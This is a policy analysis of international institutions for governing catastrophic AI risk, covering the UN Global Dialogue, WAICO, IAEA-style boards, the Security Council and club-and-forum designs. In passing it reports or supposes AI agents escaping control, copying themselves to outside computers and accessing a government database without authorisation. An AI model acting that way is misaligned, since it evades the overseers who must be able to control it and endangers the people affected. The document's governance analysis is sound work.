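The Global Dialogue held its first session in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. According to Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance inaugural meeting*, its mandate is to "facilitate open, transparent and inclusive discussions on AI governance", and it also aims to support sustainable development and narrow digital divides. Safe, secure and trustworthy AI was one of four themes on the agenda, alongside opportunities and implications, the AI divide, and human rights and oversight.

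Before the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, co-chair Egriselda López, El Salvador's ambassador, presented it as a universal forum that should produce tangible outcomes, according to Digital Watch's *UN prepares first Global Dialogue on AI governance ahead of Geneva meeting*. The main outcome so far is a summary by the two co-chairs. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* picks out AI divides, capacity and infrastructure, human rights, children and international cooperation as recurring themes.

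Participants in a discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarised were mildly positive about the Geneva talks. More than one saw them as the first real chance for Global South governments to shape AI governance, while others found them abstract. Urvashi Aneja and Aarushi Gupta of Digital Futures Lab, an Indian research group, value the Dialogue partly because there are few alternatives. "Avenues for multinational and multistakeholder cooperation are shrinking rapidly," they write in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026).

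There is therefore a strong case that participation in the Dialogue is fair, but the Dialogue has no rules for anyone to accept or reject. The United States sent an adviser who stressed adoption and economic growth, and it risked no obligation by attending. Its attendance is not evidence that it would accept an owner with the same membership and real duties.

### What governments asked for

Before the Geneva session, the organisers spent six months consulting governments, companies, researchers and civil society, and received more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, according to IT-Online, while most other groups put safety first. Capacity-building means helping a country get the staff, equipment and institutions it needs to use and regulate AI.

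The response by CCG and GNI (2026), an Indian research centre and an international internet-rights group, reproduces the question, which let each respondent choose up to four of seven themes. A government could choose both capacity-building and safety, and many probably did, so the result does not show that governments don't care about safety. It also doesn't measure concern about loss of control in either group, because the safety option was so broad that a respondent worried about fraud or biased hiring software would have ticked the same box as one worried about runaway agents.

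Even so, the ranking suggests how a universal owner might spend its money. A ministry in Zambia has very little influence over a laboratory in California but can do a great deal with trained staff, so it makes sense for it to ask for training. If such governments held most of the votes on the budget, an owner founded to prevent a catastrophe could gradually come to spend most of its money on aid and little on safety.

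The founders could reduce this danger by naming loss of control in the treaty and reserving part of the budget for it. They could also train engineers in skills such as tracing a hostile program and disconnecting a data centre, which are useful against ordinary criminals every week and would help against a runaway agent if one appeared. Rich states could pay for this training in return for a promise from the recipient states to keep an emergency contact on duty.

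A vague promise of help would probably not be enough. The South Centre, an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, asks in its *SC Statement to 1st Global Dialogue on AI Governance, July 2026* (2026) for existing commitments to be "backed by financing & measurable progress". Members would probably be sceptical of an owner that offered money only after they had accepted new duties.

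### WAICO's founding agreement

WAICO has signed up many of the states that Western-led bodies left out. Twenty-nine founding states signed on 16 July 2026, Dominica on 30 July, and Brunei, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam on 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). One more state had joined by November.

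SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* lists all 37 members, with 16 in Asia (where it counts Russia), 13 in Africa, five in Latin America and the Caribbean, and three in Europe. The members include Brazil, Indonesia, Kenya, Malaysia, Pakistan and South Africa, but not India, Nigeria or Mexico. SESEC cites a Chinese estimate that the members have nearly half of the world's population, but the share is closer to two-fifths.

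Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law in Greece, examined the agreement article by article. The agreement's purposes are to make human-centred AI available to all, expand cooperation in a fair and non-discriminatory environment, narrow the AI divide, and collectively address "AI risks, challenges and impacts". Its functions include matching countries that need AI with countries that supply it, building capacity, coordinating governance rules and technical standards, and encouraging open-source development. It covers only civilian AI.

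Magliveras does not list loss of control among WAICO's purposes and functions. The phrase about risks is broad enough to cover it, and WAICO could write a testing standard under its power to coordinate rules. But none of the listed functions involves incident reports, inspections or emergency meetings. A proposal on Völkerrechtsblog, an international law blog, had described a much stronger WAICO, with authority to harmonise safety standards and monitor compliance.

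Chinese leaders have at least raised the subject. President Xi Jinping said at the launch that countries should have technological monitoring and emergency response systems for AI, according to Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026). The article adds that China wants AI to stay under human control, which in practice means control by Communist Party bodies. Members who dislike Party control might still agree with China that no AI system should run beyond anyone's control.

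WAICO has two governing bodies, a Council that makes decisions and a Secretariat that carries them out. Every member sits on the Council, which elects a chairperson with regard to fair geographical distribution. The Council seeks consensus, but if that fails, it can decide by a two-thirds majority of the members present and voting. Two-thirds of all members must attend.

| Members | Minimum attendance | Votes needed at that attendance |
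|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 29 | 20 | 14 |
| 38 | 26 | 18 |

Magliveras gives slightly lower numbers, 13 votes for 29 members and one vote for three, but neither would be a full two-thirds. With 29 or 38 members, fewer than half could pass a decision. This would be useful in an emergency, but a government that had stayed away might not feel bound by the result.

The table begins with three members because the treaty needs only three ratifications to enter into force. China ratified on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) describes China as the first of the 38 to do so, which left two more ratifications needed. Magliveras warns that if few others follow, WAICO could begin as little more than an arrangement between two or three governments.

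### An answer to exclusion or an instrument of influence?

Supporters see WAICO as a remedy for exclusion. Hasan Muhammad, a columnist in Karachi, argued in *WAICO 2026 Signals a Shift in Global Tech Governance* (2026) that "the era of unilateral governance is yielding to something more representative". A Chinese state outlet published the column, so it is weak evidence of opinion in Pakistan, but its argument fits the WAICO agreement, which lets any state apply and imposes no political conditions. Guey and colleagues had predicted these open terms, as well as little overlap in membership with the Global Partnership on AI, the older group of mainly advanced economies. Only Brazil, Senegal and Serbia clearly belong to both.

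Critics see WAICO mainly as a way for China to spread its own approach. In *China's Pivot on Global AI*, Basu (2026) expected China to build agreement inside WAICO and then use it to coordinate positions at the UN. China already has experience of this from 2024, when it sponsored a General Assembly resolution on AI. The resolution passed by consensus, with support from a group of 80 countries and UN bodies that China chairs with Zambia.

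Michael Caster of the human rights group ARTICLE 19 makes a similar argument in CEIAS's *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026). Caster thinks WAICO could influence what officials regard as normal by training them, setting technical standards and building networks, even if it never replaces another institution. In Caster's view, it would spread an approach in which the state controls information and human rights matter little.

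In the same collection, Veronika Blablová, a researcher at CEIAS, a Slovak institute that studies Asia, considers WAICO less ambitious than that and describes it as mostly a "container" for projects China was already running with individual countries. Chinese standards may then spread because members use Chinese models and equipment, whatever the Council decides. This could help or harm safety. Blablová notes that some leading Chinese models have been easier to trick into unsafe behaviour than comparable Western ones, so better testing through WAICO would benefit many users.

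The agreement limits China's formal power. Magliveras mentions no Chinese veto, so other members could in principle outvote China. China's informal power is much greater, since it proposed the organisation, houses the headquarters and offers members models and training. It is also Africa's largest bilateral creditor, according to *How China-Africa Relations Are Shaping the Geopolitics of AI* (Ninsiima Melissa, 2026). The agreement lets companies donate money if the Council approves, so Chinese influence could grow if Chinese developers became the main donors.

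The evidence is consistent with both readings. Governments may join WAICO because other bodies ignored them, while China invites them because it wants their support. Even if the critics are right, the original complaint remains unanswered. If the United States and Europe dislike China's influence over WAICO's members, they could offer those members a real role in another body.

WAICO's first choices will provide better evidence. The Council might appoint a secretary-general from outside China, buy training from several countries, or publish test results that embarrass a Chinese company. If it does none of these things and WAICO's members start voting with China on AI at the UN, the critics will have a much stronger case.

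### Disagreements within the Global South

Governments in the Global South are keeping their options open. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on chip and mineral supplies, in late June 2026. It signed the WAICO agreement three weeks later, and President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev praised China's leadership at the launch. Kazakhstan supported the Call for Control in September, as did Kenya and South Africa, which are also founders of WAICO.

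Latin America is divided. Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua and Venezuela signed the WAICO agreement in July. Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, has argued that AI must not become the privilege of a few countries. Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador and Panama joined Pax Silica, an American-led supply group, in June. El Salvador's government also supplied a co-chair for the UN's universal forum that summer.

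Some speakers from developing countries doubt that China can represent them. According to TNW's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), an Asian diplomat told Reuters that China "portrays itself as speaking up for developing countries who are being left behind". The word "portrays" suggests that the diplomat did not fully endorse this claim, although the diplomat also said that China had made progress with training in Southeast Asia.

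Basu, an Indian scholar, argues that developing countries "should not be forced to choose" between China and the United States, observing that they use Chinese products selectively and also see value in human rights safeguards. Basu wrote in May 2026, two months before the signing, that developing countries had not yet endorsed China's new institution. Many have now signed, but signing commits them to little because the treaty does not require them to change how they govern AI.

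Others think that owning AI infrastructure matters more than having a seat. *Who Writes AI's Rules When Someone Else Owns the Machines?* (2026), from the South African Institute of International Affairs (SAIIA), argues that "whoever owns the machines sets the terms for everyone else". Africa has about 1% of the world's data centre capacity. SAIIA wants South Africa and its BRICS partners to pool resources and own more of the infrastructure, because it considers their sovereignty "rented" otherwise.

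Melissa is more optimistic about the power African countries already have, writing that Africa "is not simply a spectator of global AI developments". The continent has critical minerals, attracts investment in digital infrastructure and is a growing market for Chinese models. These could give African governments bargaining power, but the investments can also make them more dependent on China.

These views would lead to quite different owners. SAIIA's argument implies that votes are of little use without computing power, so a poor country might do better to ask a club for chips than for a seat on its council. Basu would care more about whether countries could work with several powers and keep human rights safeguards. Muhammad would probably accept nothing less than representation. An owner could offer chips, a choice of partners and votes together, but offering only one of them would not satisfy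 the whole Global South.

### Does a seat for every state make a body legitimate?

When each state has one vote, people in small states have much more voting power than people in large ones. Dominica has about 70,000 inhabitants and China about 1.4 billion, so a resident of Dominica's share of a vote in WAICO is roughly 20,000 times a Chinese resident's. The two-thirds of UN members with the smallest populations have about 8% of the world's people. In WAICO, if all 37 states on SESEC's list ratified and only the minimum 25 attended, 17 votes could carry a decision. The 17 least populous members have about 145 million people, or 4% of the 37 states' combined population.

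Votes in proportion to population would give China and India more than a third of the total between them and leave small nations with almost none. Equal votes can reasonably be defended because a catastrophe could destroy any country, and each has its own government and laws to protect. This is as true of Dominica as of Bangladesh, although Bangladesh has more people at risk. Equal votes are harder to defend when a majority imposes large burdens on others than when it votes to issue a warning.

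Some governments on WAICO's list also have a weak claim to speak for their people. Myanmar's generals seized power in 2021, and Sudan's army has been fighting a rival force for control of the country since 2023. Buchanan and Keohane argue that the consent of such governments does much less to make an institution legitimate than the continuing consent of democracies.

An owner of AI risk would still want these governments as members, because a government that controls its country's networks can disconnect a server there, whether or not its people chose it. Their membership widens coverage, but the owner should not present it as approval by the people they govern.

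In the consultation before Geneva, most groups other than governments ranked safety first, which suggests that even elected governments may have different priorities from their citizens. But companies, universities and campaign groups do not represent the public either. They chose to respond, and many have staff paid to do so. Inviting them to speak is a sensible way to learn what governments have overlooked, but it is a poor substitute for a vote.

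The most practical weakness of universal membership is that many states lack the staff to use their seats. Tanner and colleagues write that all 193 UN members attended the meeting in Geneva. CADE counted delegations from 163 countries, and the co-chairs said only that participants came from "over 100", according to Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. If CADE is right, around 30 countries sent nobody, even though the meeting was held partly for their benefit.

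South Africa has far more expertise than most developing countries, but in April 2026 its communications minister withdrew a draft national AI policy because at least six of the 67 academic references it cited did not exist. SAIIA reports that officials had used AI to write the draft without checking the results. A smaller country might have only one official who understands AI evaluations. If the owner sent out 300 pages of test results on a Friday and held a vote on Monday, that official could do little except vote with an ally.

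Training would help, but the present offers are modest. *Xi Bids for Global Leadership at 2026 World AI Conference* (Thome, 2026) reports that Xi promised developing countries 5,000 places in AI training and seminars, or about 37 for each of the G77's 134 members if spread evenly. This is enough to introduce many officials to the subject, but a short seminar will not equip them to dispute a laboratory's test results. If all the teachers come from one power, the trainees may also learn to see the risks as that power does.

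Small states can gain influence by sharing experts. The Alliance of Small Island States has had little money and few diplomats in climate negotiations, but its members coordinate their positions and have used outside lawyers and scientists. They campaigned for years to limit warming to 1.5°C, and the 2015 Paris Agreement includes that figure as a goal. A similar group on AI could employ ten good evaluators for thirty governments, none of which could recruit such a team alone.

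An owner could also pay for permanent staff for G77 members. At $100,000 a year per specialist, two for every member would cost about $27 million a year, less than half the £50 million a year that Britain's institute started with. These specialists could question the owner's evaluators, prepare their ministers for votes and respond to alerts. They would be much less able to check the most important evidence themselves, because the laboratories would still decide who had access to their unreleased models.

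## Small councils inside wide memberships

A body open to every state can still limit which members see a laboratory's records or vote on each decision. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has combined a wide membership with a small governing board since 1957, and several proposals for AI would separate membership from decision-making in other ways. Each of these designs has to let a few states act quickly and give the others a reason to accept what those few decide.

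### The IAEA's reserved seats

Every IAEA member has one vote in the General Conference, which meets once a year. The Conference approves the budget, admits new members and elects most of the 35-member Board of Governors, which runs the agency. On most other subjects, the Conference can only make recommendations.

The IAEA's Statute reserves some of the Board's seats for states that lead in nuclear technology. Each year the outgoing Board designates the ten members "most advanced in the technology of atomic energy". The Statute divides the world into eight regions, and the Board also designates the most advanced member in any region without one of the ten, which currently brings the total to 13. The General Conference elects the other 22 members for two years, mostly by regional quotas, and they cannot run again immediately. The eleven states elected in September 2025 (IAEA, 2025) included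 Jordan, Niger and Peru, none of which has a nuclear power station.

No state has a veto on the Board, which decides most questions by a simple majority. If all 35 members vote, such a decision needs 18 votes, so the elected members could outvote all the technical leaders.

This balance took decades to reach. *A Long and Tiresome Journey* (Mayhew, 2026) traces the argument from the beginning using the agency's archives. The draft that the United States circulated in 1955 had 16 seats, ten of them reserved. Denmark warned of "a new division of nations into groups of unequal status", and India's delegate feared that industrial countries would recreate colonialism in the atomic age. Egypt wanted countries to prove their claims to be advanced. Belgium replied that there could be no agency without the countries that produced uranium. Belgium's own uranium came from the Congo, then its colony,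 which gave India's complaint some force.

Governments settled on 23 seats, of which the Board would fill 13. It still fills 13, because later enlargements mainly added elected seats. In 1999 the members approved the most recent amendment to enlarge the Board, which would raise the total to 43 seats, but too few have ratified it for it to take effect. VCDNP, the Vienna research centre that published Mayhew's history, counts 12 member states that cannot sit on the Board because they belong to no regional group.

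An AI owner could copy the annual designation, which lets reserved seats go to different countries as the technology changes, without a new treaty. Egypt's question would be harder to answer, because ranking countries by computing power could put a different one in tenth place than ranking them by notable models. The founders could ask an independent scientific panel to publish the ranking each year, which would at least stop sitting members from choosing the measure that suited them.

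Reserved seats also go to states regardless of their conduct. In June 2026 the European Union (2026) called it "unacceptable" that Russia, a designated member, was violating Ukraine's sovereignty, but acknowledged that the Statute bases designation on technology. An AI council would face the same complaint if a member's laboratory had just caused an accident. Keeping that member would still be better, because the other states would need its test records.

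### What the IAEA could and could not do about North Korea

When IAEA inspectors think a state has broken its safeguards agreement, they report to the Director General, who informs the Board. If the Board finds the state in non-compliance, it calls on the state to fix the problem and must report the finding to all members, the UN General Assembly and the UN Security Council. The Board can suspend technical help and recommend that the General Conference suspend the state's membership rights, but only the Security Council can impose sanctions.

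North Korea had told the agency that it separated about 90 grams of plutonium on a single occasion. In 1992 the inspectors' samples indicated that it had separated plutonium several times. The agency asked in February 1993 to visit two sites where it suspected North Korea was hiding nuclear waste. North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. On 1 April the Board found North Korea in non-compliance by 28 votes to 2, with China opposed, and referred the case to the Security Council.

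The Council asked North Korea to reconsider but imposed no penalty. A 1994 agreement with the United States froze the known plutonium programme, and IAEA inspectors monitored the freeze for eight years. When that agreement collapsed, North Korea expelled the inspectors and left the treaty. The Board referred the case again in February 2003. The Council imposed nuclear sanctions only in October 2006, days after North Korea's first nuclear test and more than 13 years after the first referral. The IAEA has had no inspectors in the country since 2009.

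The small Board reached a finding against North Korea within two months of the refused request, and China could not block it. In June 2025 the Board found Iran in breach of its obligations by 19 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions, although Russia and China voted against. But a finding could not force North Korea to open a site it wanted to keep closed. An AI council could vote just as quickly that a developer had hidden a dangerous test result, but it would then depend on the developer's government to act.

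Copying the IAEA would raise a further problem for AI, because the agency has far weaker rights in the five states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty allows to have nuclear weapons. These states choose which civilian sites to open to inspectors, and their weapons programmes remain closed. An AI agency with the same rules could inspect Brazilian laboratories thoroughly but American and Chinese ones only by invitation, although most of the danger is in the United States and China. To avoid this, the founders could let a state hold a reserved seat only while it admits inspectors to its frontier laboratories. Washington and Beijing might refuse those terms, but without them the two countries would get reserved seats in return for very little.

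### The Security Council as owner

The UN Security Council could also own the risk itself. It has 15 members, including five permanent ones (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States). The UN Charter obliges all 193 UN members to carry out the Council's decisions, so the Council could legally order them to act on runaway AI, which no other existing body could do. Once the Council has identified a threat to international peace, its decisions can include sanctions or military force.

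The Council can also move fast. In September 2001, 17 days after the attacks on New York and Washington, it required every state to freeze terrorists' assets and make financing terrorism a crime. A similar resolution on AI could require every government to name an emergency contact and give an official the power to disconnect a server. Some governments would object, as they have to earlier resolutions of this kind, that 15 states were writing laws for everyone else.

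The Security Council held its first two formal meetings on AI in July 2023 and December 2024, according to Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025). It held a third in September 2025. The meeting of 23 September 2026 was the first to focus on the safety risks of increasingly capable systems, including loss of control, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). The UN's scientific panel had just described the Hugging Face break-in in a separate brief, which shows that it can report on loss of control between its annual reports, though it has no duty to. On the day of the meeting, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics.

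France, which held the Council's monthly presidency, invited four speakers from outside government. *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council* called for developers to show independent experts that a system is safe to train as well as safe to release, and for licences and compulsory liability insurance. According to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), Sam Altman of OpenAI asked for rapid incident reports and secure channels for sharing newly discovered weaknesses. Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed common global tests for loss of control, ways to verify states' commitments, and a notification system for serious incidents. Clément Delangue of Hugging Face suggested requiring companies to share full agent traces, which are step-by-step records of what an agent has done.

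In June, before making this request, Amodei had wanted to start with a coalition of democracies. The two plans are compatible if the coalition supplies chips and defence while a wider group agrees on tests. But China would have little reason to trust global tests if it thought the coalition had written them.

The permanent members disagreed about what should happen next. France wanted governments to write rules within the UN. The British foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, said the United Kingdom would use its G20 presidency next year to seek a single set of global standards (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council that it could be a risk*). Michael Kratsios, speaking for the United States, rejected any "new global governance structure". Russia's representative said that each state should decide on its own controls and that dialogue should proceed by consensus,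 Xinhua reported in Chinese. China called for cross-border emergency cooperation and a leading role for the UN, and invited more countries to join WAICO, according to Xinhua. The meeting does not appear to have produced a decision.

These statements suggest which resolutions would avoid a veto. A resolution requiring developers to obtain international licences would probably fail, since the United States and Russia both oppose that kind of control. A duty to name emergency contacts has a better chance, because it resembles what the United States has already agreed with China. According to Xinhua's *Humanity should use, govern emerging technologies in responsible manner* (2026), China told the Council again on 24 November that the UN should be the main channel for governing technology. But China could veto anything aimed at its own laboratories.

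A permanent member of the UN Security Council can veto binding measures even when its own conduct is the problem. If the Council were responsible for catastrophic AI risk, Russia would have the same power over AI as the United States without contributing a comparable laboratory, and could use that power to bargain over Ukraine. The Stimson Center, an American think tank, points out that the permanent membership still reflects the world of 1945. India and Japan would have no permanent seat.

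The Council would be much better at convening states, because permanent members cannot veto procedural decisions. In January 2022 Russia tried to stop a meeting about its troops near Ukraine, but ten members voted to hold it and it went ahead. Nine members could call a meeting about an escaped American AI agent even if the United States objected.

A veto can also end existing monitoring. In March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that reported on violations of sanctions against North Korea. If the Council ever created an AI inspectorate, the mandate should be permanent, so that a hostile member would need nine votes to close it.

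The Council has no technical staff who could recognise a dangerous model, so it is better suited to receiving another body's findings than to producing its own. Those findings will lead to little action if they concern a permanent member.

### Tiers within one body

One organisation can also give its members different rights. In 2024, Adan, Guest and Araujo, writing for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, proposed core, associate and observer membership for the Network. They also suggested a small secretariat with permanent positions for the countries with the most developed institutes, which at the time were probably the United States and the United Kingdom. Between one and three other core members would hold rotating positions.

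Working groups would let members cooperate on some subjects and not others. An associate member could help define what counts as an AI incident without seeing how the core members test models for hacking ability. Countries that already share intelligence might keep the most sensitive methods among themselves. AI companies could join some groups as observers, but not those that set the Network's priorities.

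However, the criteria for each tier have awkward results. Core members would be countries with a safety institute or an equivalent national body. Australia and Kenya, two of the ten founding members, had no institute in November 2024, so a strict reading would have made them associates. A country that does serious safety work could also be kept at associate level indefinitely for geopolitical reasons, an option included with China in mind. The Network could reduce this problem by stating what an associate must do to become a core member and setting a deadline for the decision.

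The case for permanent seats has also weakened, because American enthusiasm for safety institutions soon faded and Britain took over as coordinator. Seats that members had to renew every two years would have made it easier to adapt to these changes.

In *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, written before the Paris summit of February 2025, Velasco, Martinet and colleagues (2025) propose splitting the AI summits into two tracks with different participants. Track 1 would deal with the governance of advanced AI. It would admit countries under published criteria, such as their AI capabilities, legal authority over leading developers, concentration of experts and regulations. Leading companies would also take part. In Track 2, a broader set of countries would discuss how AI can serve the public interest.

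The criteria for Track 1 suit loss of control better than a test of shared values would, because China would clearly qualify. The thirty authors include the Chinese experts Xue Lan and Zeng Yi, so the idea has at least some support in China, though not all of them endorsed every recommendation. Regular reviews would also let a country join when its first frontier developer appears.

The plan is much less fair to states that bear the risk without building the technology. Ghana might be invited to discuss AI in farming while Track 1 discussed an agent that could disrupt Ghanaian banks. Track 1 members would also choose the summits' hosts and run the steering committee for both tracks. The plan would be fairer if Track 2 countries could join any Track 1 session about systems on their territory and received the same incident warnings as Track 1 members.

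A summit can use either arrangement without a treaty, but it cannot bind anyone. Tiers would therefore determine who helps write promises but would not make governments keep them.

### A club that evaluates and a forum that gives it a mandate

Governments could instead divide the work between two bodies. A club of capable states would evaluate models and coordinate responses, while a universal forum would set the club's purpose and receive its reports. Adan and colleagues suggested a loose version, in which the Network would give UN bodies technical expertise and faster procedures in exchange for legitimacy. Velasco and colleagues also wanted the summits to work regularly with both the UN and the Network.

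Many of the parts already exist, but no agreement connects them yet. They include the Network's evaluators, the UN's scientific panel and Global Dialogue, and the US-China channel for alerts. The Center on International Cooperation expects that coalitions of like-minded states, the US-China agreement and the UN's universal processes might eventually come together in the UN.

Suppose the club's evaluators discover that a new model can copy itself to outside computers. They alert the club's members within hours and send the forum's secretariat a short finding that leaves out the method, so that few people see the dangerous details. The secretariat then warns every state. At its next session, the forum asks the club to explain any delay and decides whether to change the club's instructions.

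The arrangement becomes difficult when the two bodies disagree. In March 2011 the Security Council authorised states to protect civilians in Libya, and NATO took command of the operation. Its bombing helped rebels overthrow Muammar Gaddafi. Russia and China complained that NATO had gone far beyond its mandate, and both cited Libya when they vetoed resolutions on Syria. NATO's members replied that civilians could not be safe while Gaddafi's forces were attacking them. The Council had no practical way to settle the argument, because ending the mandate early would have required the agreement of the countries doing the bombing.

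An AI forum could have the same trouble with its club. The club might judge a model safe enough to release while most of the forum wanted it stopped. If the founding texts did not specify which body was responsible, each could blame the other after an accident.

The forum has the better claim to hold the overall duty because its members include the states that would suffer from an accident, and it could appoint different evaluators if the club performed badly. But without evaluators or laboratories of its own, the forum would be responsible for something it could not do. It would therefore have to delegate specific duties to the club, with deadlines, and agree beforehand on who decides each kind of dispute.

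| Dispute | Who should decide | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to send a warning | Either body, and neither can stop the other | A false alarm usually costs less than silence |
| Whether to ask states to disconnect servers | The club at first; the request lapses after a few days unless the forum confirms it | The club is faster, but the servers may be outside its members |
| Whether a test is good enough | The club, which must answer the forum's objections in public | Most governments cannot judge the details |
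| Who may see a dangerous method | The club, with a few experts chosen by the forum | A full report to every state would probably leak |

These rules still could not make the United States or China close a laboratory. If the club refused to show its evidence to the forum's experts, the forum could not carry out its duty. It should then say publicly that it cannot vouch for the model, so that other governments could restrict the model's use or protect their networks.

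### A club that opens up over time

A club may also start with the most committed states and admit others later, as Downs, Rocke and Barsoom advised. The founders have good reason to promise later admission, because the promise makes exclusion look temporary. Governments outside the club will believe the promise only if its terms limit the founders' discretion over whom to admit.

North Macedonia is still not a member of the European Union, because every existing member can add another demand before admitting it. The country became an official candidate in 2005. Greece objected to its name, and North Macedonia made the large concession of changing it in 2019. Bulgaria then blocked the start of negotiations in 2020 over a dispute about history and language.

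An AI club would therefore need a published list of requirements, such as a regulator with power to stop a training run, an emergency contact who answers within an hour, and laboratories open to foreign evaluators. It should set a deadline of perhaps six months for each application, leave the assessment to people the founders do not employ, and admit applicants by a two-thirds vote. The founders would have to pass the same assessment. Otherwise they could demand inspections from China that American laboratories had never accepted.

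Applicants should also be able to meet the requirements without changing their political systems. Amodei's coalition would admit countries that accept its democratic values, so it seems unlikely to expand to China. FATF, by contrast, admitted China in 2007 and has grown from 16 founding members to 40.

Accession can still be slow and unequal. China applied to rejoin the world trade system in 1986 and joined the WTO only in 2001. Each existing member could bargain for better access to China's market, and China accepted some obligations that the founding members did not have. Thorough negotiations make sense for trade, but a developer could train several generations of frontier models in the 15 years that China's accession took.

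Founders may also have good reasons to keep their privileges. They pay the initial costs and open their laboratories before anyone knows whether the club will work. They might never start it without some protection against newcomers outvoting them. A new majority might, for example, demand that they share dangerous models or relax tests it found inconvenient.

These privileges tend to outlast the reasons for them, because the states that hold them can usually block a change. UN membership has grown from 51 states to 193, but the Security Council has the same five permanent members, and all five must ratify any amendment to the Charter. IAEA members agreed in 1984 to add a designated seat for China, but the amendment didn't take effect until 1990, even though the leading states supported it.

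If reserved seats had a time limit, the founders would have to win support to keep them. The Non-Proliferation Treaty required its members to decide after 25 years whether to extend it, which gave states without nuclear weapons some influence in 1995. They agreed to extend it indefinitely, and in return the nuclear powers promised to finish a test ban treaty and work towards disarmament. When disarmament later disappointed the other states, they could no longer threaten to refuse an extension. An AI club could let its founders' reserved seats expire every five years unless two-thirds of all members renewed them. The technical rules and emergency duties should continue without a vote, so that a dispute over seats could not suspend the safety work.

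### The designs compared

The ratings below assume that the United States and China both take part, or eventually join in the case of an expanding club.

| | Universal body with reserved seats | Tiers within one body | Club plus universal forum | Club that expands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Coverage** | High: any state can join, and leaders get seats | Medium: many can take part, but lower tiers have few duties | High for warnings, low for inspection, which reaches only the club | Low at first, then dependent on accession |
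| **Depth** | Medium: a majority can set rules but cannot enter a laboratory by force | Medium: core members can accept stricter duties | Fairly high inside the club, where members can agree on more | High at first, since founders choose strict rules |
| **Speed** | Medium: the treaty is slow, but a small board can vote quickly | High: it needs no treaty, and a small core can meet at short notice | High for alerts, slow when the bodies disagree | High at first, but each accession takes time |
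| **Expertise** | Medium: leaders sit on the board, but the body must recruit evaluators | High in the core, which has the institutes | High: existing institutes do the testing | High: founders can be chosen for it |
| **Consent** | Fairly high: all members elect most of the board | Low: lower tiers can speak but not vote | Medium: every state helps set the mandate but cannot enforce it | Low until outsiders have a fair way in |

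The Security Council would have wider coverage than any of these, because its decisions bind every UN member. But it would have very little depth wherever a permanent member's laboratory was involved, and most states would have no vote.

American opposition affects some designs more than others. A universal body with reserved seats needs a new treaty, and Kratsios has rejected new global structures. The Network's ten members could agree to create tiers, but the United States is one of them and could object. Britain or Singapore could regularly send the UN panel summaries of their own test results without asking Washington, if the companies allowed it. An expanding club could also begin without the United States, but it would then have to offer terms that an American government might one day accept.
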